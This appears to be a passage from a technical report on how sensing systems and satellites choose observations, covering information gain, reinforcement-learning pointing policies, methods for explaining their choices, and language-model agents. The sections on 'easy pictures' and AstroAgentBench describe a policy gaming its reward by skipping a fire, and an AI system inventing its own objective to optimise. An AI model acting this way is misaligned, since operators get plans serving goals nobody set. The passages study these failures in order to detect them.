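Here z is a possible result and b′ is the belief after it. With one step left, the planner chooses the action with the largest expected information gain. With more steps, it considers every result, the best action after each, and so on.

Satsangi and colleagues tested this on a simulated person walking among ten cells, each with its own camera. The system could use one camera at a time. Planning ahead helped only slightly when the person stayed put 90% of the time, and more when she moved more often. It helped most when the system could use the cameras only 15 times in 50 steps. The one-step planner used up its 15 observations early, while the planner that looked further ahead saved observations for when it had lost track of her.

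Once the planner that looked ahead had a good estimate of where the person was, it also switched to watching the neighbouring cells, because she might walk into one of them next. A camera supervisor might be puzzled to see a camera pointed at an empty cell, but a simpler policy that always watched her most likely cell took longer to find her again after she moved.

### Why greedy choice is often good enough

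Exact planning quickly becomes impractical as the number of possible sequences or sets of observations grows. A greedy method picks the most informative observation, then the one that adds most to it, and so on. It often does well because observations have diminishing returns. A second look at the forest would add only 0.21 bits to the first look's 0.53, so the greedy method picks the fire next.

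The mathematical name for diminishing returns is submodularity. If F(S) is the information from a set of observations S, then F is submodular when

F(S + x) − F(S) ≥ F(T + x) − F(T)

for every set T that contains S and every observation x outside T. Krause and Guestrin (2012), in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, show that in this case the greedy method gets at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the information in the best set of the same size. They also prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless P = NP.

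The guarantee requires the sensor readings to be independent once the hidden state is known, which means the sensors' errors must not be linked. Two pictures taken through the same haze might break this condition.

Krause and Guestrin give an example where diminishing returns do not hold. Two fair coins are tossed, and the goal is to learn whether they landed differently. Seeing either coin alone gives no information about the answer, but seeing both reveals it. A greedy method would assign each coin zero value and might never observe either. Pictures used to detect change can pose the same problem, because one picture may reveal nothing without another to compare it with.

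The guarantee also weakens over time. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) extends the greedy guarantee to choices that depend on earlier results, but Satsangi and colleagues note that information gain is not known to meet the required condition. Their own bound for a changing world is (1 − 1/e)^(2t) after t steps, which is only about 6% for three steps. In their tests on data from shopping-mall cameras, the greedy version nearly matched the slower planner, performing far better than the bound guarantees.

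### Choosing a robot's next viewpoint

Robots that inspect objects make this choice each time they move a camera. In *Receding-Horizon Next-Best-View Planning for Highly Occluded Target Perception*, Yildiz and Raja (2026) tested when planning further ahead helps. Their robot arm carries a camera and must see as much as possible of an object, such as a mug behind panels.

The software divides the space into small cubes. For each cube, it stores the probability that something solid fills it and the probability that it belongs to the target. A viewpoint earns credit for the uncertain cubes it might reveal:

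credit for a cube = its entropy × the chance of a clear line of sight

If two nearer cubes have a 20% and a 50% chance of being solid, the chance of a clear line of sight past them is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. A cube behind them with 1 bit of entropy then scores 0.4. The full score also favours hidden regions that are probably solid and penalises long camera movements.

The planner generates ten possible sequences of three viewpoints and predicts how each view would change the map. The camera moves to the first viewpoint of the best sequence and takes a picture. The planner then discards the other two viewpoints and plans again. The table shows how much of the target region the camera had covered after 20 views in simulation.

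| Scene | One view ahead | Three views ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mug, lightly hidden | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| Mug, heavily hidden | 34.2% | 63.8% |
| Model rabbit, lightly hidden | 60.6% | 54.0% |
| Tomato plant, no panels | 95.7% | 92.8% |

Planning ahead helped greatly when panels hid most of the mug. When the target was easy to see, the greedy planner did about as well or better, with one-thirtieth of the calculations and much less movement. The extra computing does not explain the gain on the hidden mug, because when Yildiz and Raja had their planner evaluate 30 single views at each step instead of ten sequences of three, it covered only 34.5%.

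The results on a real robot are less clear. With the mug behind four panels, the planner covered 90.2% and the greedy method 78.6%, but a camera that moved at random covered 88.0%. The planner still produced a much more accurate shape than random movement did.

To explain a move, an operator would need the two viewpoints that the planner discarded. The camera may have moved to a position with a poor view of the mug because the next position had a good one. If the log contained only the moves the robot made, a sensible choice could look like an error.

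These methods also need an up-to-date belief. In *Motion-Uncertainty-Aware Next-Best-View Planning for Moving Object Reconstruction* (2026), scores became unreliable when the object moved between planning and observation. Predicting its motion helped, but only if the robot could reach the new viewpoint in time.

### The noisy TV

Researchers who study curiosity in AI reward an agent for exploring, even when exploring achieves nothing else. One early approach rewarded prediction error, so the agent went wherever its predictions were poor. Random static on a television can't be predicted, so an agent with this reward may stay and watch it.

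*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the noisy TV problem to 1991 work by Jürgen Schmidhuber. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested it by adding a television to a virtual maze and giving agents an action that changed the channel. The agents learned far more slowly, although some eventually reached the goal consistently.

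Expected information gain, calculated correctly, avoids this problem. The static would be just as hard to predict if the agent knew everything else about the maze, so the two terms in the second formula cancel. Prediction error leaves out the subtraction. A satellite rewarded for prediction error might keep photographing sunlight on the waves in the harbour, since no two pictures would match.

The effect still appears in recent tests. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an agent rewarded for novelty spent roughly two to four times as long in a noisy room as a goal-directed agent. Their success rates differed less, falling by about 11% for the novelty-rewarded agent and 8% for the goal-directed one.

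One remedy is to reward improvement instead of surprise. In the method of Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, the reward is

expected error of the previous model − error of the current model

Static gives the agent no reward in the long run because the agent never gets better at predicting it. Hou and colleagues compared their method with six others on a simulated car in a valley, and measured how much of the range of positions and speeds each one explored. Adding noise reduced their method's coverage by 12.4% and the others' by 33% to 86%.

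Without noise, the remedy covered less than the best rival, 76.5% against 91.2%. With noise, it led that rival by 67.0% to 61.0%, but results varied so much over five runs that this lead is weak evidence. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) points out that a model's error can stay level, or even rise, while the model is still learning, in which case a reward based on falling error would steer the agent away from something worth studying.

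### Informative but useless

Bits measure how much an observation reveals, not whether anyone can use it. Lindley designed his measure for experiments whose aim is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world" (quoted in *Active Inference with People*, 2026), whereas most satellite operators need to reach decisions.

*Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design for Decision-Making* (2024) defines the value of information as the expected utility of the best decision after the observation, minus that of the best decision before it.

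Suppose sending a crew to a fire or a spill costs 10 units, and failing to send one when needed costs 100. Inspectors will visit the forest next week whatever the picture shows.

| Site | Expected gain | Expected cost without a look | Expected cost with a look | Value of the look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, wildfire | 0.46 bits | 10.0 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| C, oil spill | 0.12 bits | 5.0 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| D, illegal clearing | 0.53 bits | Unaffected | Unaffected | 0 |

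The most informative picture now has no value, and the least informative is worth almost as much as the picture of the fire. The harbour operators would not send a crew without looking, but would send one after an alarm.

*Action-BED* (Rossa, Phillips and Rainforth, 2026) connects the two measures. It proves that maximising information gain is the right strategy when the task is to report probabilities and the penalty is −log p, where p is the probability given to what turns out to be true. For other tasks, its method chooses observations that minimise the expected loss from later decisions. An operator who asks a system to maximise information gain has therefore chosen the probability-reporting task, perhaps without realising it.

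Even this approach assumes that whoever receives the data will make the best decision. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) drops that assumption and values an observation by how its users will actually respond. If the harbour authority sends a crew only when a spill is more than 50% likely, an alarm that raises the probability to 32% will not change its decision, so the observation is worth 0 instead of 3.1.

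Costs are often hard to agree on, and a simpler remedy is to count only information relevant to the question of interest. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) does this for systems that choose their own training data, by measuring information about future predictions instead of all the model's internal parameters. In *Making Better Use of Unlabelled Data in Bayesian Active Learning* (2024), choosing data by information about the parameters sometimes did worse than choosing at random, while the prediction-based measure reliably improved results.

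### Gain calculated from a wrong model

All of these values depend on the system's model. Suppose smoke over the forest has reduced the sensor's accuracy from 90% to 60%, but the model still contains the old figure. The true value of a look is now 0.03 bits, but the system calculates 0.53. If an alarm follows, the system will raise the probability of clearing to 90% instead of the correct 60%. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) calls this a double impact, because the system uses the same faulty model to choose the data and to interpret them.

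Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, illustrate the problem with a search for two signal sources. When some readings were corrupted, the standard method explored poorly and failed to locate both sources. Their alternative, which gives less weight to apparent outliers when updating the belief and choosing where to measure next, found both sources.

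This caution can slow learning when the model is right. In a test on choosing when to measure a drug in patients' blood, the alternative did worse than the standard method when the model was correct and generally better when it was wrong. Its users also have to decide how strongly each reading should influence the belief, and Barlas and colleagues have no automatic way to set this before the data arrive.

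Tang and colleagues instead multiply the information gain by two factors. One favours observations that resemble the cases the model will later have to predict, and the other favours places where new data should counteract the model's built-in error. This gave the lowest prediction errors in their three misspecified test problems. But when Barlas and colleagues tried it on their drug problem, with outliers and a wrong noise model, its errors were much higher than those of the other methods, so a remedy for one type of model error may not work for another.

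*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) proposes choosing the observation that would be most informative if the model were wrong in the most damaging way. Operators would still have to decide how wrong the model might be.

### Hypotheses the model does not contain

A model can also leave out the true explanation. Suppose the forest system considers only illegal clearing and intact forest, but a storm may have felled the trees. The sensor detects missing trees but not what removed them. If the real probabilities are 40% for clearing, 20% for a storm and 40% for intact forest, two alarms in a row should raise the probability of clearing to 66%, but the system calculates 99%.

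The system then has little reason to look again. Its remaining entropy is less than 0.1 bits, so no observation can score higher than that, not even a visit on foot, which would reveal the storm damage at once. A third satellite picture would score 0.03 bits. The explanation for moving on would list every hypothesis in the model, but the operator would have to notice that storms were missing.

Barlas and colleagues note that many robust methods assume the truth is in a known set of candidates, so those methods don't help here. Their own method doesn't need that assumption, but they tested it with outliers and misspecified noise, not with missing causes. In this example the alarms wouldn't look like outliers, because the clearing hypothesis predicts them.

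Operators can add a hypothesis for "some other cause", but they would have to guess how likely it is and what the sensor would record if it were true. Rainforth and colleagues say simpler rules can work better when nobody can build an accurate model. For example, a rule that sends someone to check one in twenty alarms on foot would eventually find the fallen trees, however confident the system was that someone had cut them down.

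## Pointing policies learned by reinforcement

A planner that calculates which observation would be most informative needs a model of what each one might show. Reinforcement learning replaces much of that calculation with trial and error. A program controls a simulated satellite through a very large number of choices, earns points for good pictures, and changes its behaviour to earn more. The resulting policy can choose a target within milliseconds, but it may not contain a reason for its choice that an operator could look up.

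### Training in simulation

The designers first have to define three things:

- The state is the information the policy receives, such as the battery charge and the sites coming into reach.
- The actions are the choices open to it, such as photographing a site or waiting.
- The reward is the number of points it earns after each action.

During training, the policy tries actions, including poor ones, and an algorithm makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The designers then usually freeze the policy and load it onto the satellite. The policy no longer receives rewards in flight, so the reward affects where the satellite points only through what the policy learned in training.

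### Learning when to take a picture

*Learning-Based Planning for Improving Science Return of Earth Observation Satellites* (Breitfeld, Candela and colleagues, 2025) trains policies for the kind of look-ahead satellite that JPL later flew with hand-written rules. In the simulation, each picture uses 5% of the battery and the satellite regains 1% at every step, so it can take pictures only about a fifth of the time. A picture of clear ground earns 100 points, partly cloudy ground 10 and cloud 1. A second task gives the same points for different kinds of storm. The clouds and storms come from real satellite data, and the team tested the policies on days not used for training.

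The reinforcement learning method, Q-learning, fills in a table. Each row is a state, which combines the battery charge as a whole percentage with six yes-or-no facts: whether the sensor can reach each of three types of ground (clear, partly cloudy and cloudy) now, and whether each type is visible in the look-ahead. That gives 101 × 2⁶ = 6,464 rows. The two columns hold the values of taking a picture and of waiting. If taking a picture has the higher value, a fixed rule picks the best type of ground within reach and aims the sensor at the spot of that type closest to straight down.

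After each simulated action, the algorithm updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the state, a the action, r the points earned and s′ the next state. The learning rate, α, is 0.4, and γ, which makes later points count slightly less, is 0.99. Suppose the table's entry for photographing partly cloudy ground is 900. The satellite takes the picture, earns 10 points and reaches a state where the better action has an entry of 930. The new entry for the picture is 900 + 0.4 × (10 + 0.99 × 930 − 900), or about 912.

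Ordinary training did not work well enough because many rows rarely came up. The team instead stepped backwards through the saved images and tried both actions at every battery level, which is possible only in a simulation.

The study also tested imitation learning, in which a small neural network learned to copy the decisions of an optimal planner that had access to the satellite's whole path in advance. The table shows how many of the planner's points each method earned.

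| Method | Cloud avoidance | Storm hunting |
|---|---|---|
| Random pictures straight down | 25.9% | 14.1% |
| Best hand-written rule | 87.5% | 82.6% |
| Imitation learning | 95.8% | 91.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 98.7% | 94.7% |
| Optimal planner | 100% | 100% |

The hand-written rule had the same view of the ground as the learned policies, so the comparison is reasonably fair. The rule already achieved most of the gain over random pictures, and learning closed most of the remaining gap.

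The Q-learning policy never photographed clouds and left its sensor off 84% of the time, although the battery required it to be off only 80% of the time. Breitfeld and colleagues think it learned to save power because clear ground was common in the training data and likely to appear soon. If so, it might wait too long in a cloudier region. Photographing clouds in the extra 4% of steps would have raised its score by less than half a percent, so the policy had little incentive to use the spare power.

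This table lists both values, so an operator can look up any decision. But the values summarise thousands of simulated futures, and the table doesn't show which ones gave waiting the higher value.

The imitation policy is harder to explain. The planner it imitates may have waited for a clear patch far beyond the look-ahead, in which case the network learned to wait without having that patch in its input. The network also outputs a probability, and the software takes the picture at random with that probability. A replay could therefore produce a different decision unless the operator has saved the random number.

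### Choosing among the next 32 requests

Breitfeld's policies decide only when to take a picture. In *Learning Policies for Autonomous Earth-Observing Satellite Scheduling over Semi-Markov Decision Processes*, Stephenson, Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub (2025) trained policies to decide which picture to take. Their simulated satellite can tilt forwards, backwards and sideways, and has up to 10,000 requests for pictures of places around the world, each with a priority between 0 and 1.

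The state includes the satellite's position and motion, along with details of the next 32 requests along its path: each request's priority and location, how far the satellite would have to turn, and when the site comes into and goes out of reach. The policy picks one request, and the reward is that request's priority if the satellite gets the picture and zero otherwise. Training took 24 hours on 32 processor cores and covered 11 to 14 years of simulated flight. The trained policy takes about 10 milliseconds per decision.

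The team compared it with a planner from Stephenson and Schaub's *Optimal Agile Satellite Target Scheduling with Learned Dynamics*, which searches for the best sequence of pictures much as Khan's solver does. When many requests were spread evenly over the Earth, every learned policy beat the best plan the planner found in an hour. When requests clustered in cities, the best policies earned only 77% as much as the planner in the densest cases. Up to 10% of the pictures they attempted there also failed, because the sites went out of reach before the satellite finished turning.

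If this satellite doesn't photograph the harbour, the policy may not have seen the request because it receives only the next 32, it may have preferred another request, or it may have chosen the harbour and run out of time. A log of each state and action is enough to show which of these happened. The 32-request limit matters, since in crowded cities the planner sometimes picked a request more than 64 places down the list. But policies that received 64 requests sometimes did worse than those that received 32, probably because the longer list was harder to learn from.

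Only the second reason requires an explanation of the policy itself. Its network has two layers of 2,048 units each, so it has far too many connections for anyone to read.

### Splitting the reward into parts

One way to explain a choice is for designers to split the reward into named parts before training, so that the program learns a separate Q-value for each part. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) traces the technique to a 2017 method for faster learning, which other researchers proposed using for explanation in 2019.

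For a look-ahead satellite, the accounts might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Part of the reward | Take a picture now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Clear ground | 820 | 870 |
| Partly cloudy ground | 70 | 62 |
| Total | 890 | 932 |

The satellite waits because taking a picture now would gain 8 points from partly cloudy ground but lose 50 from clear ground later. This contrastive explanation is faithful if the policy chooses the action with the highest total. The 870 is still a prediction and may be wrong.

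*A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) demonstrated the method on a robot arm that grasps objects and a flying agent that lands, and turned the parts into charts and template sentences. The method is harder to apply to Stephenson and colleagues' policy, which uses one network to choose actions and another to estimate future reward. Splitting the reward estimate would not split the first network's scores, which determine the choice of action.

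### Copying the policy into a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of simple questions, such as whether clear ground is within reach and whether the battery is above 20%. To explain a policy, researchers record many states and the action the policy chose in each, then train a tree to predict those actions. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counts 34 works that copy a policy into a more readable form, half of which use trees.

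*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) compared trees with two simpler kinds of model for copying policies on Atari games and simulated physics tasks. Trees generally did best, and the copies still performed competitively. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) presented a way to make copies from a fixed set of recordings, which could suit operators who have logs but can't keep querying the original policy.

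The usual test is how often the copy agrees with the original, but this can be misleading. The Q-learning policy above kept its sensor off 84% of the time, so a tree that always answers "wait" would agree with it that often while explaining nothing. Even a tree with 99% agreement may be wrong about the unusual choice an operator is asking about. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) raises the more basic objection that agreement with a black box doesn't show that the copy works in the same way.

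The operator can avoid this problem by flying the decision tree instead of the network. The tree's tests then determine the choice, and a simulation can show by how many points the change lowers the score.

### Heat maps

If the state is an image, a heat map can show which parts affected the policy's output. One early method blurs a small patch, measures how much the output changes, and repeats this across the image. Other methods trace the calculation backwards through the network or use its attention weights.

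Neither of the satellite policies above receives an image, so a heat map would not apply to them. A related method, SHAP, works on lists of numbers and gives each input a share of the credit for the output. Breitfeld and colleagues hope to use full images in future, which would make heat maps relevant.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested researchers' interpretations of these heat maps. They found 46 claims based on them in 11 papers about game-playing agents. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

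They then trained their own agents on two Atari games and changed the games to test such explanations. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The heat map highlighted the area around a gap in the wall, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at gaps. If so, the highlighted area should have followed the gap when the researchers moved it sideways or mirrored the wall, but the pattern changed.

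In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player. Replacing the score with false numbers made the agent play worse, by amounts that depended on the numbers, but hardly changed the score's brightness on the map. A third hypothesis was that the agent watched for nearby enemies, but moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on their brightness on the map.

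These results are stronger evidence against the stories than against the maps. The agent may have treated a gap on the left differently from one on the right, in which case the map was accurate and "it aims at gaps" was a bad summary. Atrey and colleagues tested only two games and one training method, but their advice applies more widely. They recommend using a heat map to form a hypothesis, then changing the scene to test it. If a map highlights smoke at site A, an operator could move the smoke in the simulator and see whether the satellite still turns towards it.

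### Counterfactual states

A counterfactual state is a situation close to the real one in which the policy would have chosen differently. The operator supplies the real state and the action they expected, and the software searches for a small change to the state that would make the policy choose that action. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) did this for Atari games by training a network to redraw the screen.

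The redrawn screen may not make sense. Saulières reproduces an example from Ms. Pac-Man, in which the software had to produce a screen where the agent would have moved left instead of right. The 2021 method produced a screen without Ms. Pac-Man, and a later method produced one in which she was partly visible and in a safe place.

Such explanations are easier to produce for Breitfeld and colleagues' table. If the satellite waited at 42% charge, the operator can read down the rows until the action changes, perhaps at 47%.

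The inputs Stephenson and colleagues used overlap, as the cloud and sharpness scores did in the weighted-score example, so changing only one can be misleading. Moving the harbour in the simulator is safer because the simulator then recalculates the turning angle and viewing times. Atrey and colleagues changed the game itself for the same reason.

### Checking explanations by running the policy

Many of these methods still lack thorough tests. Saulières reviewed 238 works on explaining reinforcement learning. Only 55 of them compared their explanations with another method's, and only 55 included a user study.

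Recent work relies more on rerunning the policy. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) tested explanations of policies that play Crafter, a survival game. It treats counterfactuals and edited states as faithful because the software checks each one against the policy's decision. It treats SHAP as useful but possibly noisy evidence. The paper scores an explanation by having a language model read it and predict what the policy will do in a new situation.

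Gozlan and Goldman (2026), in *SPOTting the Future*, run a policy forward in a simulator and draw its likely actions and their consequences as a tree. In their case study, this revealed later behaviour that methods limited to a single moment could not show. The method would suit a satellite that waits before taking a picture, since the best explanation for waiting may be the clear picture it takes 40 seconds later.

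Maier and colleagues rebuilt the Atari console in software to test explanation methods on a system whose workings are completely known. Their version matches the reference version exactly on 64 games. Researchers can compare a method's explanation with the real mechanism, which could expose a bad method but doesn't reveal how a trained agent makes its choices.

Researchers also have not agreed on a single test of faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that criteria differ in what they compare, how they score each comparison and how they combine the scores, and can rank the same explanations differently. An operator who wants to know what would change a choice should probably prefer a test that changes the input and reruns the policy.

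### Tests on sensor-pointing policies

None of these four methods appears to have been tested on a learned policy that points a working sensor, though such policies are already in use. NASA's Carruthers Geocorona Observatory, a spacecraft that studies the outermost part of Earth's atmosphere, has used deep reinforcement learning as its default scheduler since its mission began.

The closest attempt, for sensors that track satellites and debris, copies a trained policy into a simpler probability model. It then uses the copy to generate counterfactuals that explain why the policy selected one object over another. These explanations can only be as faithful as the copy. Powell and Riccardi also used argument graphs to explain a learned satellite schedule, but, as described earlier, the deciding factor was sometimes just the scheduler's preference.

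Breitfeld's and Stephenson's teams learned about their policies mainly by counting what the policies did. The counts showed that one policy never photographed cloud, and that another completed fewer requests than the planner but chose ones with higher priority on average. Counts describe actual behavior but can't explain why a policy made a particular choice.

### When easy pictures pay too well

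A policy learns to earn points, whether or not the points match what the operators want. Suppose a clear picture of ordinary ground earns 10 points and takes 4 seconds, while a picture of the suspected fire earns 50. Turning to the fire and back takes 26 seconds, long enough for six ordinary pictures worth 60 points. The policy will learn to skip the fire and photograph nearby ground. Its designers wanted fires to matter five times as much as ordinary ground, but did not allow for the time spent turning.

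Breitfeld and colleagues' simulation could have a similar problem. It doesn't reduce the reward for photographing the same location again, and moving the sensor takes no time or energy. The Q-learning policy took about 7,800 clear pictures per simulated day, and its score would have been the same if many of them had shown overlapping areas. The team lists both issues as future work.

A high score can't reveal this kind of fault. Comparing the policy with an optimal planner can't either, because the planner maximises the same points and would skip the fire too. Operators need measures that are not part of the reward, such as how many different places the satellite photographed, or what share of the fires in its look-ahead images it went on to observe. If the number of pictures rises after an update while either of these measures falls, the policy has probably found an easy way to score points.

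The operator can then force the simulated satellite to photograph the fire and compare the scores. Here the loss is 10 points, so the fire's reward has to exceed 60. Splitting the reward into parts could also help, because the total for fires would be close to zero. But, like a score breakdown, it can't show that the reward lacks a term, such as one for variety.

The fault can also be in the training algorithm. Stephenson and colleagues found that the standard version favoured high-priority requests too strongly, because it discounted future rewards by the number of decisions, regardless of how long each took. Suppose one request is worth 0.9 and takes two minutes, while three others are each worth 0.4 and take 40 seconds. The first earns more per decision, but the other three together earn 1.2 in the same two minutes. Discounting by elapsed time improved the results.

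The form of the reward also matters. Quevedo Mantovani, Nagano and Schaub tested binary and linear rewards for a satellite taking pictures under uncertain cloud cover. If a binary reward treats any picture with less than 30% cloud as a full success, a picture with 29% gets the same reward as a clear one, so training doesn't favor waiting for a better view. A linear reward would be higher for the clearer picture, but it might also reward many pictures that are too cloudy to use.

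Correcting a reward takes more work than correcting a weight in Rubin's scheduler, where staff can recalculate the scores at once. The designers have to retrain the policy, and the new version may also behave differently in places that have nothing to do with fires. Running both policies through the same recorded passes would show every choice that changed.

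## Language models that choose targets or explain the choice

Designers usually have to retrain a learned policy to change what it looks for. A language model takes instructions in ordinary English, so an operator can change its task by editing a sentence. The model can also write a fluent explanation for any choice, though the explanation may have little to do with how the choice was made.

Language models can interpret images that a sensor has already taken, plan which images it should take, and put an explanation of that choice into words. At least two teams had used them to interpret images in orbit by late 2026. The evidence on planning comes mainly from simulations, and good evidence on explanations comes mostly from outside the space field.

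### What NAVI-Orbital decided

On 16 April 2026, software aboard the satellite YAM-9 interpreted images of the Earth without help from the ground. NASA JPL built the software, NAVI-Orbital, with Loft Orbital, which operates the satellite. Loft Orbital's *YAM-9* (2025) dates the satellite's deployment to 28 November 2025.

*NAVI-Orbital* (2026), by Juan Delfa Victoria and colleagues, describes a system built around Gemma 3, a Google DeepMind vision-language model small enough to run on a laptop. Gemma 3 takes in images and text and produces text. The system uses three programs, which the team calls agents. An orchestrator coordinates the steps, a detector classifies and summarises each image, and a dialogue agent answers operators' questions about the results.

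Operators give the system a new task by uploading a new prompt. The news site ScienceAlert quotes the researchers as saying that teaching a satellite to recognise a new feature used to require writing command sequences, revalidating the onboard software and sending up new program files. They call the new process "re-targeting", which appears to mean changing the feature that the model looks for in each picture, for example from bridges to flooded roads. The model classifies scenes, describes them and answers questions, but its listed tasks do not include aiming the camera. In the four-site example, NAVI-Orbital could report smoke at site A once the satellite had photographed it, but something else would have to choose site A.

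In tests on the ground, the system put 88.2% of 7,960 images into the right category, such as beach, farmland or mountains. The first report covers only two live captures in orbit. They show that the system works on a real satellite, but they are far too few to give an error rate there. The team did not test prompts written to mislead the model, and describes its findings as "a feasibility result rather than as a robustness characterization".

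Loft Orbital wants later satellites to do tasks such as watching a coastline for oil spills and reporting only when they find one. The model would control which pictures people see, even if it never moved the camera. If the satellite deleted the other pictures, operators could not check them for missed spills. *Payload Operation Using On-Board Vision Language Model* (2026) describes a similar use, in which a model ranks images for transmission to the ground.

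### Too slow to aim, for now

A model that interprets images could in principle help aim the camera during a pass, but it would have to be quick. JPL's Dynamic Targeting allows six seconds to analyse the look-ahead image and 60 to 90 seconds for the whole sequence.

Some models are fast enough to use on board a satellite. *Payload Operation Using On-Board Vision Language Model* reports that a relative of Gemma 3 took less than two seconds per response on a satellite processor drawing about 15 watts. But in *Resuming Vision-Language Inference across Onboard Interruptions* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model processed only eight frames in a typical three-minute session in orbit, about one every 22 seconds. Heat was also a problem. On one satellite, running the model heated the computer's enclosure from 45°C to 55°C in 48 seconds, at which point the satellite cut the power.

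The OrbitWeaver software saves the model's progress so that the model can continue after a shutdown, and it did so during a 72-hour trial on two satellites. This is useful for working through stored images, but it would not help much with a fire that passed out of view while the computer was off.

*SAT-Edge-Agent* (He and Xu, 2026) describes a system that combines an ordinary object detector with a language model. In ground tests, it took an average of 29.4 seconds to handle one image, of which the detector took only 0.9 seconds. If such a system had to aim a camera, the detector could supply the position at once, and the language model could write its summary later.

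He and Xu separate the two outputs similarly. The detector produces a structured record of each object's type, position and confidence score, which other software receives before the language model writes an optional summary for the operator. In one example, the detector found seven aircraft. If the summary had listed eight, the record would still have contained seven, and anyone could have compared the two. This arrangement limits the damage from errors like those GPT-3.5 made when it described the Strathclyde satellite schedules.

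### From steering to writing programs

Language models have also chosen where to look, though not yet on a working satellite as far as published tests show. *SpaceMind* (2026) describes an agent for servicing spacecraft that had to find a target outside its camera's view. Following a written search procedure, it turned right six times by 15 degrees and then left nine times before it found the target. It was then facing 45 degrees to the left of its starting direction, so three left turns would have been enough. An operator could trace the detour to the procedure, which swept one way and then the other.

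Carrasco, Nedungadi and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Language Models as Operator Agents in the Space Domain*, had models directly control spacecraft in a simulation based on the game Kerbal Space Program. Their earlier models had struggled with raw decimal figures and with the spacecraft's frame of reference, so the researchers limited the controls to full thrust, full reverse or no thrust along each of three axes, which gives 27 combinations.

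Scheduling a fleet of satellites involves far more numbers than that, and newer tests let the model write a program to handle them. *AstroAgentBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave five AI systems a set of space-planning problems, with documents, data files and standard software libraries. Each system had two hours to write and run its own planning code and submit a plan. A separate program then recalculated the orbits, viewing angles and resource use, and scored any impossible plan zero.

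The table shows average scores for the four types of problem that involve taking pictures, with five test cases of each. Higher is better.

| Problem | Weakest AI system | Strongest AI system | Best specialised solvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling satellites that can tilt | 36.4 | 72.9 | 76.0 |
| Selecting photographs for one satellite | 37.5 | 61.9 | 60.9 |
| Covering a region | 17.7 | 73.2 | 86.4 |
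| Stereo pairs | 0.0 | 68.9 | 96.1 |

The strongest systems roughly matched the specialised solvers at choosing from a list of possible pictures, but did worse when they had to work out the geometry themselves. All five systems used models that have since been overtaken, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so the scores probably understate what current models can do.

Two of the systems produced a feasible plan in all 35 cases, which included three other types of problem, but a feasible plan can still be nearly worthless. A stereo pair needs two pictures of the same place from suitably different angles. The system using Kimi K2.6 scheduled pictures that the satellites could take, but the pictures often didn't form pairs, and the system averaged 0.25 points. Another system kept relying on its own simulator after the official checker had given different results.

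The most worrying failure for an operator came from the system using Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes treated the data files as a full description of the task, made up a plausible objective and optimised that. Such a system could accurately explain every picture in its plan in terms of a goal that nobody had set. An operator could catch an invented goal by asking the system to write down what it is maximising before it plans. Some of the stereo failures were partly due to the benchmark, because its instructions were ambiguous about which direction counted as a positive sideways tilt.

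Feasibility is easier to check automatically. *Satellite Intelligence* (2026) recommends having conventional software test a model's proposals before anyone authorises them.

### A model writes the rule and a search applies it

A language model can influence a schedule without choosing any of the pictures. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model-Assisted Adaptive Heuristic Search for Agile Earth Observation Satellite Scheduling*, had a model write a scoring formula, which a conventional search program then used to build the schedule. The formula has the form

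score = Σ w(a) × f(a) + Σ v(a, b) × f(a) × f(b)

Each f is a feature of a possible observation, on a common scale. The model sets the weights w, as Rubin's staff do for their telescope. The model also picks some pairs of features to multiply and gives each pair a weight, v. Software rejects the formula if it contains an unknown feature or a weight outside the permitted range.

The search uses ant colony optimisation, which builds many schedules, choosing each observation partly at random. An observation is more likely to be chosen if it has a high score or appeared in good schedules earlier in the search. The search considers only observations that satisfy the limits on time, turning and energy, so even a bad formula can't produce an impossible schedule.

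The model gets two chances to revise its formula, after 20% and 45% of the search. Each time, it receives a progress report, which includes any high-priority requests still missing from the plan, and proposes a correction. The software then builds four pairs of schedules. Each pair has one schedule with the correction and one without, both built using the same random numbers. The software accepts the correction only if the average improves and the corrected schedule is better in more pairs than it is worse.

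In six simulated cases with three satellites and 50 to 200 requests, this method earned 4.3% to 9.6% more than the best of five conventional searches, and about 8% to 14% more than an ordinary ant colony search. The experiment doesn't show how much of this gain required a language model, because none of the other searches used the same form of formula with weights set by hand or by simple trial and error.

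### Why a written rule is easier to inspect

Wang, Liu and colleagues were interested in better schedules, but their approach also makes the model's contribution easier to check. Suppose a model starts from the weighted score used earlier for the four sites and adds one term:

0.2 × priority × chance of clear sky

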